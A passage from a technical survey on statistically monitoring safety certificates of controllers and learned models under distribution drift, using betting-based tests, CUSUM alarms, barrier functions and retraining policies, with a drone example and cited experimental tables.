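It is not known in advance when the certificate will fail or which bets will work best. The monitor therefore starts with one unit of capital in reserve and uses it to open new groups of betting accounts during operation, with a different strategy for each account in a group. It raises an alarm when the total capital in the reserve and all accounts reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted false-alarm probability.

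This resembles the earlier scheme in which later tests have smaller starting values, but here the amounts may depend on past data. An operator could fund a new account whenever a disturbance monitor gives a warning, and the total false-alarm probability would stay within δ. If δ is 1% and the operator reserves a tenth of the capital for each of ten warnings, each account would have to grow by a factor of 1,000 to cause an alarm on its own. At a violation probability of 0.10, this takes about 111 more flights than growing by a factor of 100. The ten tests would have a combined false-alarm limit of 1%, compared with 10% for the separate tests in the previous section.

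Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the probability of an alarm before the certificate condition first fails is at most δ. For the proof, they freeze the evidence just before the first failure. Up to that point no bet has a positive expected gain, so Ville's inequality applies.

They also prove a bound on detection time, but it is loose. If the mean score is at least 0.04 on every step and δ is 5%, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of detection only after about 30,000 observations, even for an account that holds all the capital. In one of their experiments, where the mean score was 0.038, the median delay was about 2,200 observations.

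### Betting by time and place

Each account chooses its stake by predicting the next score from past ones. One strategy picks the stake that would have made past evidence grow fastest. Some accounts weight all stored scores equally, some give more weight to recent scores, and others give more weight to scores from states close to the current one. As with the adaptive bets described earlier, a poor choice of weights can delay an alarm but cannot raise the false-alarm limit.

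The hill robot takes about 600 steps to reach the hill, and its scores average zero on the way. With equal weights, these old scores make the first signs of trouble harder to detect. The median detection delay was 588 observations with equal weights, compared with 441 for the best of five time scales and 447 for the best of five distance scales.

Other simulations varied when the violation occurred. When it was present throughout, equal weights detected it after 2,126 observations, and an equal mix of the five time scales detected it after 2,183. When it began later, the delay was 3,204 observations with equal weights and 668 with the mix of time scales. The mix of time scales also detected temporary violations, after a median of 914 observations, while equal weights and the mix of distance scales each missed them in more than half of the runs. For recurring local violations, the mix of distance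 scales took 571 observations and the mix of time scales took 1,102.

The next table shows results for three control systems: a heated building, a system of tanks and a linear system under a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard type of feedback controller. Each setting had 50 runs and a permitted false-alarm probability of 5%. The last three columns give the number of runs with an alarm and, if at least half of the runs had one, the median delay, measured in observations.

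| System and disturbance | Steps that break the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| LQR, control input reduced by 5% | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
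| LQR, control input reduced by 20% | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building and the tanks, the condition fails in some states but holds on average over the run, and only the monitor that bets by location can exploit this. With the LQR controller, by contrast, the condition fails everywhere but only slightly. The mean score is about four times as large at a 20% reduction as at 5%. Since the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the excess, detecting the 5% reduction would take about 16 times as long, or about 36,000 observations with equal weights.

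Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 neural-network controllers, each with its own learned certificate, under 48 changes to the dynamics. When the certificate required only that f not rise on average, the location-based monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs, compared with about 11% for the other two. Some of the remaining runs may have had a certificate that still held, so these figures are not detection rates. Alarms rose to 78% and 81% when the certificate required f to fall by a small amount, but a stricter requirement is also easier to violate.

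A monitor for a scenario certificate can vary its bets over time without difficulty, but varying them by location changes the claim being tested. Suppose 30% of flights are in strong wind and have a violation probability of 14%, while the rest have one of 1%. The overall probability is 4.9%, so a certificate of 5% for all weather is true. A monitor that bets only on windy flights would still have enough evidence for an alarm at the 1% level after about 79 of them, or roughly 260 flights in total. Location-based bets are therefore appropriate only if the limit is meant to hold in each type of weather separately.

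### Betting on a barrier function

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to a barrier function B learned from data. At each step, the test multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ · (change in B). Since B cannot fall below zero, λ can be as large as 1/B at the current state without making the evidence negative.

Always betting this maximum, which the study calls direct monitoring, gives evidence equal to B(xₜ)/B(x₀). Its sensitivity depends heavily on the starting state. With a permitted false-alarm probability of 5%, the alarm sounds when B reaches 20 times its initial value. That threshold is 0.02 if B starts at 0.001 and 2 if B starts at 0.1. In the second case, the system may already have left the safe set when B reaches 1, before the alarm sounds.

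The adaptive method instead divides the sum of recent changes in B by the sum of their squares. The bet is zero if the first sum is negative. Each change loses 8% of its weight per step, so the result depends mainly on the last dozen or so steps. Without this decay, the first sum would equal the total change in B since the start, and an early fall could hide a recent rise.

The monitor restarts at 1 in every episode, so its false-alarm limit applies to each episode. For a drone that makes ten flights a day, a limit of 5% per flight would permit up to 183 false alarms a year. The operator can prevent this by dividing a total allowance among the flights, but the monitor then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm on each flight.

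### A threshold that changes over time

When an episode has a known maximum length of K steps, Cao and colleagues let the alarm threshold change along the way. At step t, it is

aᴷ⁻ᵗ / α,

where α is the permitted false-alarm probability for a constant threshold. With a = 1, the threshold stays at 1/α. With a > 1, it starts higher and falls to 1/α, which suppresses alarms from brief disturbances at the start of an episode. With a < 1, it starts lower and rises to 1/α.

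To find the cost in false alarms, suppose monitoring stops at the alarm or at step K. The expected evidence at that point is at most 1 if the certificate holds. An alarm at step s requires evidence of at least aᴷ⁻ˢ/α, so

Σ aᴷ⁻ˢ · P(first alarm at step s) ≤ α, where s runs from 1 to K.

For a ≥ 1, this limits the probability of a false alarm by step t to α/aᴷ⁻ᵗ, which is at most α. For a < 1, the limit over the whole episode rises to α/aᴷ⁻¹.

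The same formula would work for a drone season of 1,000 flights with α = 1%. If the threshold starts at about 5,460 and falls to 100, the probability of a false alarm in the first 250 flights is at most 0.05%. However, detection is slower. If the violation probability is 0.10 from the start, detecting it takes about 348 flights at the average growth rate, compared with 223 for a constant threshold of 100.

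A threshold that starts at 37 and rises to 100 shortens detection to about 183 flights but raises the false-alarm limit to 2.7%. A constant threshold of 37 has the same limit and takes only about 174 flights. In general, changing the threshold can reduce early false alarms, but it never raises the alarm sooner than a constant threshold with the same overall limit. Cao and colleagues show that if the threshold falls below 1/α at any step, some valid evidence process could cross it at that step with more than the permitted false-alarm probability.

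### Alarms without violations

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor from 1,000 starting states for each system, running 1,000 episodes of 400 steps from each state with α set to 5%. With a constant threshold, the highest alarm rate from any starting state in two systems with proven barrier certificates was 4.8% for direct monitoring and 0.9% for the adaptive method. With a threshold that started low, these rates rose to 11.4% and 3.5%, within the theoretical limit of 13.6%.

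They then added noise to one of these systems, an oscillator with two state variables, from step 100 onward, which made the certificate invalid. At one state, for example, B was 0.199 but its expected next value was 0.203. A third system, with a neural-network controller, had a learned barrier function that was invalid from the start. The table gives the results for a threshold that started high.

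| System | Method | Highest alarm rate from any starting state | Starting states with alarm rates above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with noise | Direct | 100% | 17.9% |
| Oscillator with noise | Adaptive | 81.5% | 79.9% |
| Neural-network controller | Direct | 69.4% | 23.8% |
| Neural-network controller | Adaptive | 95.1% | 78.4% |

The 100% result for direct monitoring comes from starting states where B was very small, so a slight rise was enough to trigger an alarm. The adaptive method worked from a much wider range of starting states, which matters more if the operator cannot choose where an episode begins.

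In the noise test, the adaptive method raised an alarm in 47% of episodes, but the oscillator never left its safe set. The alarms were correct about the barrier condition, but they would have been false alarms for an operator who promises a maximum violation frequency, because they did not indicate that violations had become frequent. Such an operator should treat a barrier alarm as a warning, like the disturbance alarms in the previous section.

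### Stopping a robot arm

The alarms were more useful when violations did occur. With the neural-network controller, the system left its safe set in 43% of episodes. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%, so about half of the exits still came too early for the monitor to prevent.

Cao and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, the policy controlled an arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or place a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced six faults, including rotated movement commands and a constant force on the hand. Combining the three tasks, ten starting states and six faults gave 180 runs of up to 300 steps each. A run was unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. An alarm locked the arm's joints.

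With the monitor, the arm left the workspace in 19 of the 180 runs, compared with 83 without it. In one run with the bottle, the alarm came at step 154. Without a stop, the same fault took the arm out of the workspace at step 206. Most of the missed cases involved strong faults that pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Evaluating the barrier and updating the monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

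These results used a threshold that started low, which raised the false-alarm limit from 10% to 27% per episode. 40 runs were unsafe with a constant threshold at the 10% level, and 65 were unsafe with a threshold that started high. No fault-free run raised an alarm. A constant threshold of 3.7 would have had the same 27% limit and would never have raised an alarm later than the one used.

Stopping made the arm safer but did not help it complete the task. The arm completed the task in 12 of the faulty runs without the monitor and in 10 with it. Completing it more often required an updated policy.

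### Earning a smaller safety margin

The third study, by Trakas and colleagues, uses betting to relax a precaution. Their robot has a safety filter based on a function h that is nonnegative in safe states. The filter predicts the next value of h with an imperfect model, subtracts a margin, and changes the planned movement only as much as needed to keep the result from falling too far below the current value. The safety condition holds if the actual value falls short of the prediction by no more than the margin.

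The robot starts with a margin known to be large enough and switches to smaller margins once they pass a betting test. Each test records only whether the shortfall exceeded the candidate margin, a yes-or-no outcome like a violation indicator.

The robot can test many candidate margins without dividing the permitted error probability among them. Any shortfall that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so a larger margin always has at least as much evidence in its favour. Trakas and colleagues use this ordering to show that the probability of approving any insufficient margin is at most δ, as it is for a single test. A drone operator could likewise test several corridor widths against one threshold to find how wide a corridor the drone needs, provided that the tests use the same bets.

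A rejection provides evidence only about the past. Trakas and colleagues illustrate this with simulated stock prices, where the "margin" is a loss that should be exceeded on fewer than 5% of days. The test approved a margin of 2.3% on day 725, when the risk of a larger daily loss was below 5%, but that risk later rose back above the limit.

To allow for such changes, the tests use the stricter limit mentioned earlier. In the main setting, the permitted risk was 30% per step and the test used 25%, leaving a buffer of five percentage points. The robot may use an approved margin only if the risk cannot have risen by more than this buffer since any time during the test. It calculates the possible increase from the changes in its state and control input and a bound on how far the disturbance distribution has moved. If the increase could exceed the buffer, the robot looks for another approved margin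 and returns to the original one if none qualifies. It also starts new tests every 50 steps, with smaller error allowances for later tests so that the allowances add up to δ.

Each method was tested in 200 simulated runs through a maze with walls and cones, where disturbances of varying size displaced the robot. The table compares the original margin with two certified versions and with quantile tracking, an existing method that adjusts the margin to keep the average frequency of excessive shortfalls near 30%. Of the certified versions, the general one used a single broad bound on the possible increase in risk, while the detailed one calculated a tighter bound from the shape of nearby obstacles.

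| Method | Mean margin, as share of original | Mission time | Steps that broke the safety condition | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 100% | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Certified, general bound | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified, detailed bound | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| No margin | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% | – |

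The detailed version was almost as fast as quantile tracking and kept the risk below the limit in every run. Quantile tracking was not designed to do that, so its risk could be higher at particular steps even with a long-run average near 30%. The general version achieved almost nothing, because its bound on possible changes was too cautious to let the robot use many of the margins it had approved. A larger buffer of ten percentage points reduced its mean margin to 82% of the original. The same change raised the detailed version's mean margin from 52% to 61%, because the stricter test made approval harder.

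The 30% limit applies to a single step and does not guarantee a safe mission. Trakas and colleagues also derive a bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe set. With a per-step risk of 30% and δ = 20%, this bound reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible approval. The robot can breach the safety condition without leaving the safe set, so the actual risk is lower, but a useful guarantee for the whole mission would require a much smaller per-step limit.

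The method also requires knowing how quickly the disturbances can change. In the maze, the researchers set this rate, but an operator facing unknown drift would have to estimate it. When they reduced the bounds on change below the justified values, the robot performed better overall, but the guarantee no longer applied.

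## Deciding when an alarm should trigger recomputation

An alarm is evidence that the certificate has failed, but it does not reduce the risk on the next flight. The operator still has to choose a response, which depends on how strong the evidence is, how long a new certificate takes and what the drone can safely do in the meantime.

### Four responses

The easiest response is to collect more data. The operator replays every flight instead of a sample and stores complete disturbance records for a possible redesign. This does not change the risk. At a violation probability of 0.10, every further 100 flights produce roughly ten violations, five more than the certificate allows.

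Tightening the constraints takes effect at once. For example, the drone might aim to stay within 1.8 metres of its path when the actual limit is 2 metres. In the earlier example with normally distributed margins, drift had reduced the mean margin to 0.64 metres. If the stricter limit adds 0.2 metres to every margin, the violation probability falls from 0.10 to about 0.046. But no theorem guarantees this figure, because the scenario certificate covers only the controller that solved the original program. Also, a drone whose motors are already at full power in a gust will not gain the extra 0.2 metres.

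Handing over to a fallback controller limits the harm while the operator investigates. The fallback could be slower flight, a human pilot or staying on the ground. It reduces performance, and the operator needs separate evidence that it is safe.

Recomputing means solving the scenario program again with data from the current environment. Only this response can produce a new scenario certificate, but it is slow. At ten flights a day, 1,000 new scenarios take 100 days to collect, so the operator needs a fallback in the meantime.

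Weak evidence is enough to justify collecting data, since doing so does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Withdrawing the certificate is disruptive and should require much stronger evidence.

### A rule with two thresholds

The following rule gives a warning when the CUSUM from the running example crosses a lower threshold and an alarm when it crosses a higher one.

```
M = 0
mode = NORMAL

after each flight:
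    I = 1 if the certified controller violates the constraint
          in the replay, otherwise 0
    M = max(M, 1) * (1 + (I - 0.05) / 0.95)

    if mode == NORMAL and M >= 500:
        mode = WARNING
        replay every flight and store full disturbance records

    if mode == WARNING and M < 1:
        mode = NORMAL

    if mode != WITHDRAWN and M >= 10000:
        mode = WITHDRAWN
        withdraw the certificate
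        engage the fallback
        order recertification

when a new certificate is ready:
    deploy its controller
    M = 0
    mode = NORMAL
```

Both guarantees hold as long as the probability of a violation, given the past, never exceeds 0.05. The first warning then comes after at least 500 flights on average, and the expected number of warnings is at most 7.3 a year. The first alarm comes after at least 10,000 flights on average and has at most a 10% chance of occurring within the first 1,000. If flights are independent and the violation probability stays at 0.02, even warnings are extremely rare.

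Neither threshold guarantees a maximum time to detection. At a violation probability of 0.10, the first-order delay is about 300 flights for the warning and 446 for the alarm. The operator therefore has about two weeks between the warning and the alarm to collect data and prepare the fallback. A warning does not weaken the guarantee for the alarm, because the operator decides whether to replay a flight before knowing its outcome. If the operator replays only some flights in normal operation, both thresholds are based on the replayed flights.

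A warning ends when M falls below 1, but an alarm does not, because after an alarm the certificate is presumed invalid until evidence shows otherwise. If the drift was temporary, the operator can replay new flights through the old controller and apply the earlier test of the claim that the violation rate is above the bound. That test allows at most nine violations in 320 flights.

### Event-triggered learning

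Control engineers face a similar decision when a controller depends on a model of the system. Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control*, learn a new model only when the observed cost of control no longer fits the old one. A linear quadratic controller minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control inputs. Over the last N time steps, this cost is

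J = Σ xⱼᵀ Q xⱼ, where j runs over those N steps.

Here xⱼ is the state of the system, and Q contains the weights for both the deviations and the inputs. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, the N states have a joint normal distribution with a covariance matrix S that the model determines. The model therefore implies the whole distribution of J, through

E[exp(ξJ)] = 1/√det(I − 2ξΩS),

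where I is the identity matrix and Ω repeats Q along its diagonal, once for each step. By Markov's inequality, J exceeds a limit κ with probability at most E[exp(ξJ)]/exp(ξκ), for every ξ > 0 at which the expectation is finite. Setting this bound to η/2 and choosing the best ξ gives an upper limit:

κ⁺ = min over ξ > 0 of (ln E[exp(ξJ)] − ln(η/2))/ξ.

Negative values of ξ give a lower limit in the same way. The trigger fires when J leaves the range between the two limits. If the model is right, this happens at any given step with probability at most η. The bound allows for dependence between successive states because S covers the whole window.

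Schlüter and colleagues tested the trigger on a random system with five state variables, which they changed every 10,000 steps. With N = 200 and η = 1%, it detected each change within 50 to 280 steps. A simpler trigger, based on the average cost and Hoeffding's inequality, took 435 to 2,480 steps and missed one change, even though they allowed it a 25% misfire probability.

They also balanced a real pendulum with a slightly wrong model. To ignore brief jolts, they set the trigger to fire only if the cost stayed outside the limits for more than 10 seconds. It fired after 17.8 seconds. The system then added an excitation signal to the control input, so that the pendulum moved enough to reveal its dynamics, and learned a new model. It used this model to compute a new controller and new limits, and the average cost fell by about half. After roughly six minutes, they attached a weight to the pendulum,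 and the trigger fired again at 374 seconds.

The limit η applies to each step separately, not to the whole run. In simulations with four billion steps, the trigger misfired on fewer than 0.01% of them. At the pendulum's 500 steps per second, a 0.01% rate would still allow one misfire every 20 seconds on average, so a long deployment needs a persistence rule or a guarantee on the average run length.

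A later version monitors the model itself. Schlor, Solowjow and Trimpe (2022), in *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning*, use a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate and its uncertainty after every measurement, to track the system's parameters. If ẑ is the current estimate, P its covariance matrix and z* the model in use, the trigger fires when

(ẑ − z*)ᵀ P⁻¹ (ẑ − z*)

exceeds a quantile of the chi-square distribution. The controller keeps the old model until an experiment has made the new estimate precise. During the experiment, model predictive control chooses inputs that reduce the uncertainty while respecting the system's constraints. Schlor and colleagues warn that this is difficult, because the controller has to plan the experiment with a model that it has just found to be wrong.

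One simulation compared three policies on a motor whose load changed twice in 3,000 steps. The table gives the average squared error of the model parameters, in thousandths.

| Period | Update after a trigger | Update at every step | Never update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole simulation | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Without the experiments | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Updating at every step was best overall because it responded immediately to the changes. Between changes, however, the motor moved too little to provide useful data, and the continually updated parameters wandered. Triggered updates are worthwhile if the system then runs long enough on the better model.

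### Replacing the model with a scenario bound

A scenario certificate gives only an upper limit on the violation probability, not a distribution of costs. The trigger therefore has to use violation indicators, and it has to be one-sided because unusually few violations do not contradict the certificate. An unusually low cost, by contrast, is evidence against a linear quadratic model. A trigger based on the parameters would also react to benign drift, so it is better suited to giving warnings.

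The learning experiment becomes a period of data collection. If the wind does not depend on how the drone flies, the drone needs no excitation signal and can collect scenarios while flying under the fallback. This takes much longer than the motor experiment, which lasted 200 steps of a tenth of a second each, because every new scenario requires a whole flight.

Schlor and colleagues can also carry over what the filter learned before the change. This isn't possible under the scenario theorem, which requires every scenario to come from the distribution the new certificate will cover. After recertification, the limit may still be 0.05, but the operator must start accumulating evidence from zero for the new controller.

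### A gate based on recent risk

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors image classifiers and other learned models and chooses how to respond to drift. The system estimates what kind of drift is under way and weighs each action's expected benefit against its cost. Each label costs 0.05 units, recalibration 0.2, abstaining 0.3, a round of adaptation 1, a return to an earlier model 1.5 and retraining 12.

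A risk limit decides which of these actions are available. At each step t, the system labels a random sample of n recent inputs and computes

U = (mean loss in the sample) + √(ln(π²n²/(6δₜ))/(2n)), with δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, U never falls below the mean loss over the sampled window. If U is at most the limit τ, the system keeps running and can make only corrections that use few resources. If U is higher, the system abstains and hands cases to a fallback, such as human review. It also schedules a return to the earlier model, or retraining if that is unavailable.

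The sampling rule resembles the two-threshold rule above. The system normally requests 8 labels. It requests 32 when the drift signals are strong or U comes within 0.02 of the limit, and 64 when U exceeds the limit. It waits at least 800 steps between retrainings and at least 400 between returns to an earlier model.

The experiments used tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), images of objects in different visual styles (DomainNet) and artificially altered photographs (CIFAR), with τ = 0.20 and δ = 0.05. Each table cell gives the total cost, the number of steps with risk above the limit and the number of steps to recovery.

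| Method | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | Altered CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without action | 3.2 / 46 / 210 | 4.1 / 63 / 260 | 2.6 / 52 / 185 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 / 3 / 74 | 64.0 / 6 / 110 | 52.0 / 4 / 66 |
| Retraining every 1,200 steps | 41.5 / 9 / 96 | 45.0 / 14 / 132 | 36.0 / 10 / 92 |
| Abstaining when unsure | 9.8 / 14 / 160 | 12.4 / 27 / 205 | 8.6 / 19 / 148 |
| Choice of actions without the gate | 18.7 / 7 / 98 | 22.5 / 11 / 141 | 16.8 / 8 / 84 |
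| Full system | 24.6 / 0 / 62 | 29.8 / 1 / 88 | 21.2 / 0 / 58 |

The full system recovered fastest on all three datasets and used fewer resources than scheduled retraining. On Camelyon17, increasing the label delay from 50 to 100 steps lengthened recovery from 62 to 78 steps. Cutting the label budget from 3,000 to 1,000 lengthened recovery to 86 steps.

These figures need caution. By the paper's definitions, recovery time is the number of steps with risk above the limit, so a 62-step recovery cannot have zero violations. The two columns must use different units or different measures of risk.

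The sample sizes do not fit the formula either. Even if all 64 labelled predictions are correct, U is 0.31 at the first step and 0.45 by step 1,000, so it never falls to 0.20. The system would stay in fallback permanently, but the paper reports unnecessary interventions on only 10% of safe steps on Camelyon17. Perhaps the experiments combined labels from several steps. At step 1,000, about 370 labels without an error would be enough to bring U down to 0.20. The results support the idea of a gate, but they are weak evidence for this bound.

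### The average is not the next observation

Lamaakal and colleagues' guarantee covers the average loss over a window of 1,024 steps, which ends 50 steps before the present because labels arrive late. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the window's average passes 20% only after about 390 steps, nearly 200 of them errors. Sampling uncertainty would usually close the gate earlier, but the theorem does not require this. The average can also hide low accuracy in one group. In the full system's DomainNet run, accuracy in the worst group fell to 61%.

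A drone operator who replays every flight knows the average over recent flights, so needs no bound for it. But that average lags behind the risk on the next flight. If the risk rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the average over the same kind of window passes 0.05 after about 434 flights, roughly when the CUSUM would raise its alarm.

A shorter window would lag less, but a gate that required passing a statistical test would often force a safe drone into fallback. With 100 independent flights and α = 0.05, a single test rejects the claim that the violation probability is above the bound only if there is at most one violation. A controller with a violation probability of 0.02 would pass the test only 40% of the time.

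### Triggered, scheduled and continuous updates

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare update policies by their total cost. With N predictions per period and a cost e for each error, it is

eN · (αr + Σ error rate in period t), where t runs from 1 to T.

Here r is the number of retrainings, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by eN. If using training data one period newer changes the error rate by at most L, the best policy retrains at most T − √(α/L) times. For example, if a retraining costs as much as getting every prediction in a period wrong (α = 1) and L is 0.01, the best policy over ten periods (T = 10) is never to retrain, even when a detector clearly shows that the data have changed. Regol and colleagues found that detectors recommend retraining far too often when retraining is expensive. Their own method, which forecasts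 the performance of old and new models, consistently did better than existing methods on seven datasets.

The same calculation works for the drone. Suppose the operator makes 3,650 flights a year and counts each violation above the certified level as one unit of loss. A recertification, including the use of the fallback while it is under way, counts as 20 units. Harmful drift to 0.10 occurs once every two years and lasts until the next update.

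If alarms trigger recertification and the average run length is 10,000 flights, each drift causes about 22 excess violations before the alarm. The operator recertifies 0.5 times a year for real drift and at most 0.365 times a year for false alarms.

With scheduled updates every P flights, drift goes uncorrected for P/2 flights on average. The optimal interval is about 2,400 flights, or eight months. This calculation favors scheduled updates because it assumes that each one fully corrects the drift, even if most of the data are old.

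Continuous refreshing replaces the oldest scenario with the newest and recomputes the controller, say once a day. Its benefit can be bounded with the same counting argument that bounds the mean violation probability. If the current set contains m independent scenarios from the new environment and one more arrives, at most 20 of these m + 1 scenarios can be support constraints, whatever the old scenarios are. The mean violation probability in the new environment is therefore at most 20/(m + 1), which falls to 0.05 after 399 flights. If refreshing never makes the controller worse than the old one, each drift causes at most about 14 excess violations on average.

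| Policy | Cost of updates per year | Excess violations per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an alarm | 17.3 | 11.2 | 28.5 |
| Every 2,400 flights | 30.4 | 30.0 | 60.4 |
| Daily, at 0.1 per update | 36.5 | 6.9 | 43.4 |
| Daily, at 0.02 per update | 7.3 | 6.9 | 14.2 |

Daily refreshing has a lower total loss than triggered updates if one update counts as less than about 0.06 violations. That is plausible for fully automatic software but not if an engineer has to approve every new controller. Scheduled updates also have a lower total loss than triggered ones if harmful drift occurs about four times a year or more. At that rate, though, the environment changes about as fast as the operator can collect 1,000 new scenarios, so no certificate would last.

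With a schedule, an operator who knows that winter winds arrive in December can also prepare before then instead of waiting for violations. A schedule also limits the harm from drift that is too small to detect quickly. For example, a rise to 0.06 causes only 36.5 excess violations a year, but the first-order detection delay is two and a half years, and by then the excess violations have cost more than four recertifications would.

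Continuously refreshing the scenarios does not guarantee that the certificate stays valid, because the operator does not know how many of the current scenarios come from the new environment. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) describes a controller that stores recent prediction errors in a buffer and draws random scenarios from it at each control step. In simulations of an aircraft and a two-tank system, it violated constraints far less often than the same controller without scenarios. But the draws are independent samples from the buffer, so the scenario bound applies to the buffer's contents and not directly to the current environment. If a dangerous gust has a 2% probability, a buffer of 100 independent errors has a 13% chance of missing it, and drawing more scenarios from that buffer cannot reveal it.

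Giving recent data more weight raises the same problem. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) used weights that grew with time in a path-planning simulation with a moving obstacle. The violation probability stayed within its limit as often as intended, but the paper doesn't prove that this holds for drifting data. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) derives optimal weights with guarantees, but only if the designer knows a limit on how far each past distribution is from the next. An operator who needs a monitor rarely knows that limit.

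### Repeated alarms

The yearly limit on false alarms already allows for restarting the detector after each one. How often a detector reacts to harmless changes depends on the signal it uses. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then tested them on red ones. A score based on the distance to the nearest training example raised an alarm after a median of 27 red wines, compared with 51 for a neural network's prediction errors. But the distance score does not use the quality ratings, so it would also react to a shift that the model handles well. It is suitable for triggering data collection, whereas prediction errors are a better reason to retrain.

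With a threshold of 10,000, the probability of an alarm within 500 flights of recertification is at most 5% if the new certificate holds. An alarm that soon is a reason to examine how the operator produced the certificate. The new scenarios may include flights from before the drift, or the environment may still be changing. Recomputing the certificate the same way would probably lead to another alarm.

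Deploying a new controller can also change the environment. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies problems in which the distribution depends on the decision. If the operator collects scenarios while controller x is running and uses them to compute a new controller y, the bound covers y in the environment that x produced, which may change once y is running. For example, a more cautious drone may fly more slowly, stay in the air longer and meet more gusts per flight. The operator can reduce this risk by making smaller changes to the controller and collecting new data under each version before certifying it.

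### Cooldowns and fallbacks that fail

A cooldown prevents a noisy detector from triggering repeated redesigns. But if it also blocks other responses, a certificate can stay in force after the operator has strong evidence against it. At a violation probability of 0.10, a cooldown of 800 flights would allow about 80 violations, 40 more than certified. Lamaakal and colleagues avoid this by applying cooldowns only to retraining and returns to an earlier model, so the fallback stays available. A drone operator should likewise withdraw the certificate at once, even if the redesign has to wait.

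Monitoring should also continue during a cooldown. Schlüter and colleagues switched their trigger off during learning because the excitation signal would have set it off, so it could not detect a further change during that time. Replay does not have this problem when the disturbances are independent of the controller, so the operator can keep updating M and act on the result as soon as the cooldown ends.

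The fallback may fail for the same reason as the certified controller. If both designs rely on the same 1,000 wind records, stronger gusts can invalidate both certificates. Lamaakal and colleagues' risk limit does not cover the fallback's own errors, and human reviewers may find unfamiliar images harder to judge. Some fallbacks are much less exposed to this risk. A grounded drone cannot stray from its path, and a grid operator who runs the full calculation for every outage does not rely on old data to decide which are safe to skip.

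A fallback that keeps the drone flying needs its own monitor from the first day, using the same gusts. After a warning, the operator can replay the next 145 flights through the fallback, which is about as many as usually remain before the alarm. If the replays produce at most two violations, the operator can reject, at α = 0.05, the claim that the fallback's violation probability exceeds 0.05. A fallback with a violation probability of 0.005 under the new conditions passes this test about 96% of the time. If the fallback fails, or if the alarm comes before the test is complete, the drone should stay on the ground until there is better evidence.

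## Recomputing the certificate after a change

After an alarm, the operator flies on the fallback and gathers data for a new certificate. The scenario bound requires independent draws from the current environment, which rules out flights from before the drift. Flights between the drift and the alarm come from the current environment, but they are not independent draws because their outcomes determined when the alarm came.

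### Bias in the flights that caused the alarm

When a CUSUM with a bet of 1.05 and a threshold of 10,000 raises an alarm, the n flights since its last restart always include at least 12.3 + 0.0724n violations. The observed violation rate is therefore at least 20% if n is 100, 13.5% if n is 200 and 9.8% if n is 500, whatever the true rate is.

The stretches that end in false alarms at a violation rate of 0.05 have almost the same mix of lengths and violation counts as those that end in correct alarms at 0.10. This is because M, the likelihood of the stretch at 0.10 divided by its likelihood at 0.05, is between 10,000 and 20,000 at the alarm, so every stretch that ends in an alarm is less likely at 0.05 by nearly the same factor. An ordinary binomial test of these flights cannot confirm an alarm, because it would give a p-value below 1 in 10,000 after every alarm, false or correct.

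A design that uses these flights would tend to draw on too many severe gusts. If the stretch starts before the drift, it also includes some flights with too few, and the two errors may not cancel.

Flights after the alarm don't have this problem. The alarm depends only on earlier flights, so if the environment has settled, the next 1,000 flights are independent draws from it.

### What old data are still good for

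The operator can keep old scenarios as additional constraints. They are fixed before the new sampling starts, so they only shrink the set X of candidate solutions, and the theorem holds for any convex X. But only the new scenarios count towards N. With 446 new scenarios, β would be about 28% regardless of how many old ones are kept. Old constraints can also make the controller more cautious than the new environment requires.

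Sometimes the operator can reweight old data. Suppose storms used to make up 20% of flights and now make up 50%, but storms and calm days are themselves unchanged. The operator can match the new proportions by keeping every old storm record and a random quarter of the calm ones, though this reduces 1,000 records to about 400. *Available Guardrails* tested reweighting on its request classifiers after out-of-scope requests had risen to 30% of traffic. Exact weights raised the share of correct answers from 75.3% to 93.5%, but the classifiers then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting did not help when only the outcomes changed, because the weights correct for changes in the distribution of inputs.

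Old data can also guide decisions made before the fresh sample arrives, such as which controller structure to use. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) give a rule for question-answering services whose models change during operation: choose the new configuration from past data, then calibrate it on fresh data. In one test, they replaced a model with a weaker one and aimed to miss the correct answer at most 10% of the time. Calibrating on fresh data gave a miss rate of 9.9%, while calibrating on the old model's scores gave 16.4%.

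### Locating the change

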